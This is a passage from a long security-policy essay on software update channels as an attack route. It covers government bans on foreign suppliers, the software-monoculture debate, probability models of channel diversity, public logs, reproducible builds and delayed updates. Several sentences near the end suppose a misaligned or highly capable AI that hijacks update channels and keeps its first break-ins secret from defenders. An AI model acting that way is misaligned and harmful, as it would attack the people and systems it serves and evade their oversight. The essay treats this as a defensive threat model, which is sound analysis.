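| TikTok law, 2024 | Data, and China's influence over what people see | No updates through American app stores unless the owner sold the app |
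| Connected vehicle rule, 2025 | Data and remote manipulation | None, because it covers new cars |
| Drone and router listings, 2025 and 2026 | Spying and attacks through foreign-made devices | Updates may continue until at least 2029 |

*Russian software disguised as American finds its way into U.S. Army* (Pearson and Taylor, 2022) reports that almost 8,000 apps contained **Pushwoosh**, the notification SDK that the Centers for Disease Control removed from its apps. The US Army had already removed one such app, which soldiers used at a major training base. Pushwoosh presented itself as an American company but had its headquarters in Siberia. Pearson and Taylor found no evidence that it had mishandled data. Its founder denied any connection with the Russian government and said the company stored its data in the United States and Germany. The experts they consulted worried about data rather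 than updates, although an SDK supplier can also change what its code does inside an app.

**Connected vehicles.** Commerce used the same executive order in January 2025 to keep Chinese and Russian technology out of new cars. The rule aims to prevent data theft and remote manipulation of vehicles (Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025)). The software bans start with model year 2027, and most of the hardware bans with model year 2030, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security. Commerce left out vehicles over 10,000 pounds because their supply chains are complex, but promised a separate rule for them (Thompson Hine's *BIS Publishes Final Rule Prohibiting the Sale and Importation of Connected Vehicles* (2025)).

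The rule allows Chinese software written before 17 March 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control alters it after that date. This exception makes sense only if Commerce worries more about later changes than about the existing code. In 2025, Oslo's public transport company tested an electric bus made by the Chinese company Yutong and found that the manufacturer could update it remotely and could in theory have stopped it from running. A Dutch bus in the same tests could not be updated remotely.

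An April 2024 law gave TikTok's Chinese owner, ByteDance, until January 2025 to sell the app's American business. If it didn't, American app stores could no longer distribute or update the app. The government said it was concerned about data and that China might manipulate what people saw. The Supreme Court upheld the law based only on the data concern.

Updates became an issue in the case when TikTok proposed that the American software company Oracle inspect its code and build the app. The government replied that Oracle would need three years to review the roughly two billion lines of code, and that ByteDance kept changing them. President Trump repeatedly postponed enforcement, and in January 2026 a new company with mostly non-Chinese owners took over the American business, with ByteDance keeping a stake of just under 20%. Oracle is now supposed to help review the code continuously, much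 like the safeguard the government had considered inadequate. The change of ownership may make this review easier to enforce, but there is still as much code to review.

**Drones and routers.** The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps a "Covered List" of equipment that it considers a security risk. New models on the list can't get the approval they need for sale. The FCC added foreign-made drones in late 2025 and foreign-made home routers on 23 March 2026. Lerman Senter's *FCC Prohibits New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers* points out that earlier listings targeted suppliers from countries such as China and Russia, while these two apply to every foreign country. Officials justified the router listing partly by the role of foreign-made routers in cyberattacks on American communications, energy, transport and water systems, according to Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Consumer-Grade Routers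 Made Outside the United States*.

The FCC also forbids changes to listed equipment, and it counts a software update as a change. These rules would have stopped millions of routers from receiving security fixes. The FCC first allowed router updates until March 2027, then in May 2026 extended this to at least January 2029 (Tom's Hardware's *FCC reverses course, allows software updates for foreign-made drones and routers* (2026)).

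By October the list also included foreign-made power inverters and advanced robots, according to Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026). Manufacturers can apply for an exemption, but they have to disclose their owners and suppliers and submit a detailed plan to move production to the United States. A factory's location doesn't determine who writes the firmware, so this condition looks more like industrial policy than protection against hostile updates.

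### The same worry in China and Europe

In 2014 China excluded Windows 8 from government purchases and dropped both Kaspersky and the American company Symantec from a list of approved antivirus suppliers. The Windows decision reflected a fear that a foreign supplier might stop sending updates. State media linked it to Microsoft's recent withdrawal of support for Windows XP, which had left many Chinese computers without security updates.

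In January 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Chinese authorities had told companies to stop using security software from about a dozen American and Israeli firms, including Palo Alto Networks and Check Point, reportedly because it might send confidential information abroad. The US Commerce Department's reasoning about kernel access for Russian security software in the United States applies equally to American security software in China.

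Germany stated the case about updates unusually clearly in March 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine. Its Federal Office for Information Security advised people to replace Kaspersky's antivirus, but did not ban it. The office explained that antivirus software has wide privileges and needs a permanent encrypted connection to its maker's servers. A Russian maker could carry out attacks itself, be forced to do so, or have its systems misused without its knowledge.

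European governments depend much more heavily on American suppliers. They worry mainly that American courts could demand their data and that the US government could order a supplier to cut them off. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied suspending its services to the court, but the court later decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German open-source package. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein is also replacing Microsoft's programs.

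Microsoft has promised to fight any order to suspend its European services, and to keep a copy of its code in Switzerland that European partners could use if the company lost. Those partners could use the code to repair flaws, but they would also need a way to deliver the repairs to existing machines. European governments have mostly responded by changing what they buy, because a sudden ban on Windows would disable many of their own offices.

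### What do bans achieve?

There is little public evidence of misuse, and most of it concerns data. ByteDance admitted in 2022 that employees had used TikTok data to try to find journalists' sources. No supplier covered by the American measures is publicly known to have sent a malicious update on a government's orders. Supporters of bans can reasonably answer that a state would save such an attack for a war, when it would be too late to change suppliers. This is a good argument for removing Russian security software from a power company, but a weaker one for removing it from a home PC.

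Techdirt's *Kaspersky Leaves U.S., Deletes Itself, Swaps Everybody’s Antivirus* objects that China and Russia can buy Americans' location and browsing data from brokers. This is a serious objection to bans meant to protect data, but it matters less for bans over update authority, because brokers don't sell the power to run code on people's machines.

Bans can be expensive for both sides. Kaspersky closed its American business, and its customers had to change products within months. The United States has set aside about $5 billion to replace Chinese equipment in small phone networks.

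The ban on Kaspersky did not necessarily reduce the number of companies that could run code on a customer's PC. Customers who moved to UltraAV replaced one such company with another, while those who relied on the antivirus that comes with Windows had one fewer, because Microsoft could already update their machines. The router measure does even less to limit companies' existing ability to send updates. TP-Link, a company with Chinese origins and the largest seller of routers in the United States, still had no exemption in late October 2026, but it can keep updating the routers already in American homes.

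Bans also do little against a third party who hijacks the update channel of a supplier the ban doesn't cover. Russian hackers reached American agencies through SolarWinds, an American company, and Ukrainian businesses through M.E.Doc, a Ukrainian program. A ban on Russian software would not have prevented either attack. Criminals or a misaligned AI would also have no particular reason to prefer a Russian supplier.

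The FCC's exemptions show that the nationality of a company's owners reveals little about the company's security. Asus received an exemption for all its wireless networking products in September 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Asus routers gain FCC's 'Conditional Approval' for sale in the US* (2026), although attackers had once sent malware through its PC update channel. MSI received an exemption for some gaming routers three years after thieves published the firmware keys for other MSI products. Both companies may have improved their security since then, but checking their ownership and factory locations would not show whether they had.

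Missing updates have caused more of the known trouble with routers than hostile updates have. In January 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had disrupted a network of hijacked routers that Chinese state hackers used to hide attacks on American infrastructure. Most were models from two American brands, Cisco and Netgear, that no longer received security updates. In April 2026 the department had to reset the settings of thousands of TP-Link routers that Russian military hackers had allegedly compromised, according to SlashGear's *TP-Link's Wi-Fi 8 Routers Just Hit Another Major Roadblock In The US* (2026). TP-Link released patches for the flaws the hackers had used. Its customers could not have received those patches if the FCC had enforced its rule against updates.

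## Would more update channels make the world safer?

More update channels would make it harder for an attacker to reach most of the world's machines, if each channel served different machines and shared few weaknesses with the others. But more channels would also make it easier to reach at least some machines. Security specialists have argued about a similar trade-off since 2003, though mostly about flaws in Windows rather than hijacked updates.

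### The monoculture argument

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) makes the best-known case for diversity. Seven security specialists wrote the report, and an industry group critical of Microsoft published it. They worried about cascade failure, in which each infected computer attacks others. Spare computers protect an organisation against random breakdowns but not against a cascade, because the spares have the same flaws as the rest. They concluded that society needed several kinds of computer, just as farmers plant more than one crop, and proposed that no operating system run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry.

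The 2003 paper "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" saw little value in splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, since that would create two monopolies. It instead recommended making Microsoft publish its technical interfaces and offer Office on Linux and Macs as well as Windows. This would have helped people leave Windows, but it would also have put more of Microsoft's code on the computers that were supposed to differ from Windows machines. Office for Mac now has its own Microsoft updater, so a remedy for shared flaws can also let one company push code to more computers.

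Some of the report's evidence was weak. It estimated that Windows had 15 to 35 times as many flaws as its competitors by roughly squaring the relative amount of code, not by counting flaws. Because of the report, Geer lost his job at the security firm @Stake, which had Microsoft as a major customer, according to Slashdot.

Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, argued that popular products suffer more from malware because they attract more attackers and because an infection spreads faster when the next computer it reaches is probably vulnerable too. Only the first reason matters much for a hijacked update, because computers download the malicious file themselves, so it doesn't have to spread from one to another.

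### The replies

Geer and Aucsmith (2003) debated the report in *Monoculture*. Dave Aucsmith, who worked on security at Microsoft, replied that diversity costs money because a company with several systems has to write its own programs for each. He pointed out that airlines don't guard against design faults by buying many types of aircraft. That is true, but an airline counts only its own costs. If every airline chose the same aircraft, each decision might be sensible, but a single design fault could ground all the country's flights.

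The technology columnist Scott Bradner (2004) accepted that an organisation using ten suppliers who shared no code would have only about 10% of its machines exposed to any one flaw. But he thought it almost impossible to find more than three suppliers of PC operating systems, so he called the danger real but irrelevant.

Bruce Schneier co-wrote the 2003 report, but in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) he found three faults in its argument. Computers with the same operating system already differ in their firewalls, settings and antivirus software, which helps explain why the Storm worm infected at most 10 million of more than a billion possible victims. Diversity is expensive, and experts can secure one system better than less expert staff can secure two. And a network with two systems is open to attacks on either.

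The first of these objections is much weaker when the threat is a hijacked update. A firewall that stops a worm will normally let an update through, because the computer requested it. The objection about cost still holds, and the Wilson Center's *Responding to the CrowdStrike Outage* adds that governments already lack the technical staff to look after several systems.

The US Air Force faced the choice in practice when it decided to put almost identical software on all its new desktop computers. Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reports on a workshop held to examine the risks. The computer scientists Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (not to be confused with Schneier) found that the answer depended on the type of attack:

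- Identical machines help against attacks on badly chosen settings, because experts can set up one configuration carefully and use it everywhere.
- They make attacks on programming errors worse, because every machine has the same errors.
- Varied machines make it easier to exploit trust between computers, because an intruder can pick the weakest one and use it to reach the others.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that the Air Force should go ahead, but with software that randomly varies details such as the memory layout on each machine. An attack written for one layout then usually crashes on another. They called this combination "a very sensible defense". It does not protect against a malicious update, however, because the operating system adapts the update to each machine's layout as it does any other program.

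The 2024 CrowdStrike outage revived the debate. EFF (2024), a digital rights group, called for tougher antitrust enforcement and for products that work together, so that customers can switch. It noted that a CrowdStrike update had disrupted some Linux machines that April and hardly anyone had noticed, because so few organisations ran CrowdStrike on Linux. An organisation with both Windows and Linux would have kept some machines running through either accident, but an intruder who controlled CrowdStrike's channels could have attacked both systems at once. ProMarket took the other side, citing Birman and Schneider's point that diversity increases the number of attacks that can succeed somewhere.

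Neither side has much data. The Air Force workshop had no figures on which type of attack was most common, and it found no sound way to measure diversity.

### It depends on what the attacker needs

Much of the disagreement comes from assuming different attackers. Suppose each channel has a 1% chance of being compromised in a given year, independently of the others. A spy or thief who needs any one of *n* channels succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 4.9% for five channels and 39.5% for fifty.

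If an attacker has a 1% chance of compromising each update channel, independently of the others, then the chance of reaching most machines is 1% when one channel serves them all. When five channels each serve a fifth of the machines, the attacker must compromise at least three. There are ten possible sets of three, and the chance of compromising any given set is one in a million, so the attacker's chance is about 0.001%.

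| How the machines are divided | Attacker needs any one channel | Attacker needs most machines |
|---|---|---|
| One channel reaches all of them | 1% | 1% |
| Three equal, independent channels | 3.0% | 0.03% |
| Five equal, independent channels | 4.9% | 0.001% |
| Fifty equal, independent channels | 39.5% | Practically zero |
| Five equal channels, 0.1% chance that all fall together | 4.5% | 0.1% |
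| Five equal channels, 0.5% chance that all fall together | 3.0% | 0.5% |

(In the last two rows, each channel still has a 1% chance of falling in total.)

Bradner was therefore too pessimistic about three suppliers, at least for this kind of attack. Dividing the machines among three would cut the chance of losing most of them to about a thirtieth. The 50% limit proposed in 2003 would cut it further if two suppliers had exactly half each, because an attacker would have to compromise both to control more than half of the machines.

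The best argument for concentrating on the security of one large supplier is that smaller ones may be easier to break into. But dividing the machines among five suppliers would make most machines easier to reach only if each supplier's yearly risk of a break-in were above about 10%, ten times that of the single large supplier.

All of this assumes that each machine has only one channel, but real computers have several. Eight organisations could run code on the office laptop described earlier. If five channels all reach every machine, an attacker who wants most machines needs to compromise only one channel, and has a 4.9% chance of doing so. By this measure, a new browser could make the world safer if it replaces Chrome on some computers, but it makes computers less safe if people install it alongside Chrome.

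### When channels fail together

Suppliers are not independent, because they use many of the same programming tools, open-source components and cloud services. Geer wrote in 2014 that the monoculture problem had moved from Windows to shared packages such as the encryption library OpenSSL, according to Slashdot. In the table, even a 0.1% chance of a shared failure makes an attack on most machines about a hundred times more likely than with five independent channels, though still ten times less likely than with a single channel. If all the risk were shared, dividing the machines among more channels would not make such an attack less likely.

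An attacker who hijacks one channel can also use it to hijack others. Engineers at one supplier use other suppliers' browsers, editors and security agents. The ChainDrop worm spread through npm by stealing one publisher's credentials after another. An AI model that writes or reviews code for several suppliers would be another shared weakness.

A very capable attacker also weakens the case for dividing the machines. If an attacker has a 50% chance against each channel, the chance of taking at least three out of five is 50%, the same as with a single channel. At 70% per channel, the attacker would reach most machines 84% of the time, so five channels would be worse than one. More owners therefore help most against attackers who usually fail, and offer little protection against an AI that could break into almost any company. Such an attacker would still need to keep its first break-ins secret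 while working on the other channels, which gives defenders more chances to notice.

### Logs, witnesses and repeatable builds

One way to limit a channel owner's power without adding another owner is to keep a public log of every release. The supplier records a digital fingerprint of each file in a list that anyone can read and nobody can secretly alter, and the updater refuses files that are not on it. A supplier or intruder then can't send a special version to a few people without leaving a public trace.

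Google's Go programming language has checked downloaded packages against such a log since 2019. Google also logs the official system software for its Pixel phones, but owners have to check their phones against the log themselves. Apple logs the software on the servers that handle some of its AI requests, and its devices won't send data to a server running anything else. But a log doesn't show whether a release is harmful. ChainDrop's packages had valid proof of origin, so they would have looked like ordinary releases. Somebody also has to read the log and investigate anything odd.

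An attacker who controls a victim's internet connection could block access to the log or show a false copy of it. Signatures by independent witnesses avoid this problem because they arrive with the update, and the updater can check them without contacting anyone. Syta and colleagues suggest that an updater could, for example, accept a file signed by half of the witnesses, or apply different rules to automatic updates and user-requested ones. They added their system to an existing log server by changing only 315 lines of code.

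Witnesses are still rare. Some small public logs use them, and the anonymity network Tor has long done something similar by requiring a majority of a small group of servers to sign its list of relays. But no major operating system or browser is publicly known to require outside witnesses for its updates. Like logs, witnesses offer little protection against a malicious version that goes to everyone.

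A reproducible build lets outsiders check that a released program matches its source code. Normally, two people who compile the same code get slightly different files, because details such as the build time and folder names end up in them. Once the developers remove these differences, anyone can rebuild the program and compare the result with the official file. An independent rebuild from clean source code would have exposed the tampering at SolarWinds.

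The developers of Debian, a Linux system, can rebuild most of its packages from source code to check that they match the published versions, and the makers of the Tor Browser can do the same with their browser. Outsiders can't do this with Windows because they don't have the source code, although Microsoft could let chosen reviewers try. Rebuilding doesn't help if the source code is malicious or if everyone uses the same compromised compiler.

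Suppliers face little legal pressure to provide such evidence. According to *S3C2 Summit 2025-07* (Hamer, Morrison and colleagues, 2026), a US executive order of 2025 required companies that sell software to the government to give machine-readable proof of how they built it, but another order soon dropped the requirement. The paper summarises a meeting of officials from six US agencies, where participants said that promises about secure development don't guarantee secure software, just as a clean kitchen can still produce dangerous food.

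### Moving security software out of the kernel

Another approach is to give each channel less privilege. After the CrowdStrike outage, Microsoft invited security companies to a summit in September 2024 to discuss how their products could work without kernel drivers. Sophos' *Standing on the Windows platform, waiting for change* (2024) explains that the security firm used five such drivers so its product could detect activity almost as it happens, block harmful actions before they take effect, and resist being switched off even on a partly compromised machine. Any replacement would have to do these jobs nearly as well.

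In November 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it was developing ways for security products to run outside the kernel. It also required its security partners to release all updates gradually. Selected partners were due to start testing in July 2025, according to CRN's *Microsoft Windows Security, Resiliency Updates*. According to OKdiario's *En 2024 un fallo de CrowdStrike afectó a 8,5 millones de equipos* (2026), the resulting Windows Endpoint Security Platform became generally available in Windows 11 on 17 November 2026, and CrowdStrike was among the companies that worked on it.

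With the new platform, a security agent runs as an ordinary process and Windows does the work that needs the kernel. Windows notifies the agent of important events, and the agent can request that Windows block an action. ilsoftware.it's *Microsoft cambia Windows 11* explains that the first version covers files, running programs, the Registry (where Windows stores settings) and the internal objects through which programs use these. Windows can also recover if an agent or one of its rules causes problems during start-up.

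A faulty update to such an agent should therefore no longer crash the computer. But the agent could still freeze, slow the machine down or block the wrong files, and a hijacked agent with administrator rights could still steal passwords or run other programs. Existing products also won't change immediately. Microsoft gave a timetable for eight suppliers, and some may keep their drivers for functions the platform doesn't yet cover. Microsoft's own code still runs in the kernel, so its power over the machine remains the same.

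In October 2026, Microsoft's updates also began to switch on memory integrity, which lets only trusted code run in the kernel, according to Help Net Security's *Windows memory integrity switches on automatically for eligible devices in October 2026* (2026). Microsoft does this only on computers that pass a readiness check, and leaves the feature off if an administrator has disabled it. A driver that a hijacked supplier had properly signed would probably still run. Organisations also received this protection through a routine update that changed how their machines worked without anyone there requesting it, which is the same power the protection is meant to restrain.

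### Delays and urgent repairs

When customers delay installing an update, other people have time to discover if it is bad. Office administrators can already set a delay for most updates. Programmers can do something similar: for example, the "minimumReleaseAge" setting in pnpm, a tool that installs npm packages, makes it ignore any version younger than a chosen age. Hamer and colleagues report that delays of this kind range from a day to several weeks.

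Waiting a day to install updates would have spared customers the malicious cPGuard and eScan updates and CrowdStrike's faulty file, because each was available for about two hours or less. It would not have helped users of CCleaner or SolarWinds, whose suppliers took weeks or months to remove the malicious code. If everyone waited a day, suppliers would lose the early reports that often reveal a problem, although security firms could still inspect the files. Machines would also need to get a release's date from a source other than the supplier's update server, such as a public log, because an intruder on that server could backdate a malicious file.

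Delaying updates by different amounts on different machines has some of the benefits of separate channels. If half of the world's PCs waited at least a day to install Windows updates, an attacker who could serve a bad update for only an hour would reach none of that half. This protection wouldn't require a second operating system.

Updates often repair flaws that attackers already know about, so delaying them also carries risk. The Slammer worm of 2003 used a flaw that Microsoft had patched six months earlier. Geer and colleagues explained that many ordinary users did not understand updates, while operators of critical systems were too worried about breakdowns to install them casually. Privacy International's *CrowdStrike* (2024) advised people to leave automatic updates on even after that year's outage, though it also favoured more diversity among suppliers.

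*Are Software Updates Useless Against Advanced Persistent Threats?* (Massacci and Di Tizio, 2023) provides some of the best evidence for waiting to install updates. It draws on reports of more than 350 campaigns by 86 skilled groups, including government hackers. More than half of the campaigns used no software flaw, and these often began with a deceptive email. Of the campaigns that did use flaws, 77% used at least one that was already public.

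The study then compared three ways of updating five common programs, including Microsoft Office and Acrobat Reader. Updating immediately gave the best protection if the update arrived before the attack. But with a one-month delay, organisations that installed every new version were about as likely to be compromised as those that updated only after a flaw had been published. Most reports gave only the month of an attack, so the study can't show whether a delay of two days is safer than one of two weeks. It does suggest that organisations gain little by installing every routine update if they take a month to do it.

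Suppliers often put urgent repairs and new features in the same update, which rules out the sensible compromise of installing the repairs at once and waiting for the features. Massacci and Di Tizio cite a WhatsApp version that fixed a serious flaw used by a spyware company, while its release note mentioned only a change to stickers. Help Net Security's *Microsoft changes how Defender for Endpoint EDR updates are delivered on Windows* (2026) reports, however, that Microsoft has begun to update its corporate security agent separately from the monthly Windows release, so an organisation could delay a Windows release without delaying the agent's updates.

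A rough calculation with invented probabilities shows how much risk a long delay can add. Suppose a company receives 12 security updates a year and waits seven days before installing each, so it spends 84 days a year exposed to flaws that already have a fix. If the yearly chance of a malicious update is 1%, and waiting would catch half of them, the delay lowers the company's risk by 0.5 percentage points. If a malicious update and a break-in through an unpatched flaw do equal harm, the delay is worthwhile only if each exposed day adds less than about a 1 in 17,000 chance of a break-in. With a one-day delay, the company is exposed for only 12 days, and the limit rises to 1 in 2,400. A short delay is therefore much easier to justify if it catches nearly as many bad updates.

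AI has made each day a known flaw goes unpatched more dangerous, as Mythos Preview's success in exploiting such flaws showed. Nobody has published a good measurement of how much faster real attackers have become since the period Massacci and Di Tizio studied, but their findings about month-long delays are probably too reassuring now.

Microsoft is encouraging customers to update faster, and claims that organisations using its Autopatch service install updates more than 40% faster than those that manage updates on their own servers, according to OKdiario. Organisations can test many non-security changes in optional previews in the fourth week of each month, before the changes arrive with the next security update, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Overhauls Windows Security For Faster AI Threat Discovery*. If a change causes problems, Microsoft can reverse it without removing the rest of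 the update. These tools let companies install fixes quickly with less fear of accidents, but they offer little protection from an intruder, who could add malicious code only to the final release.
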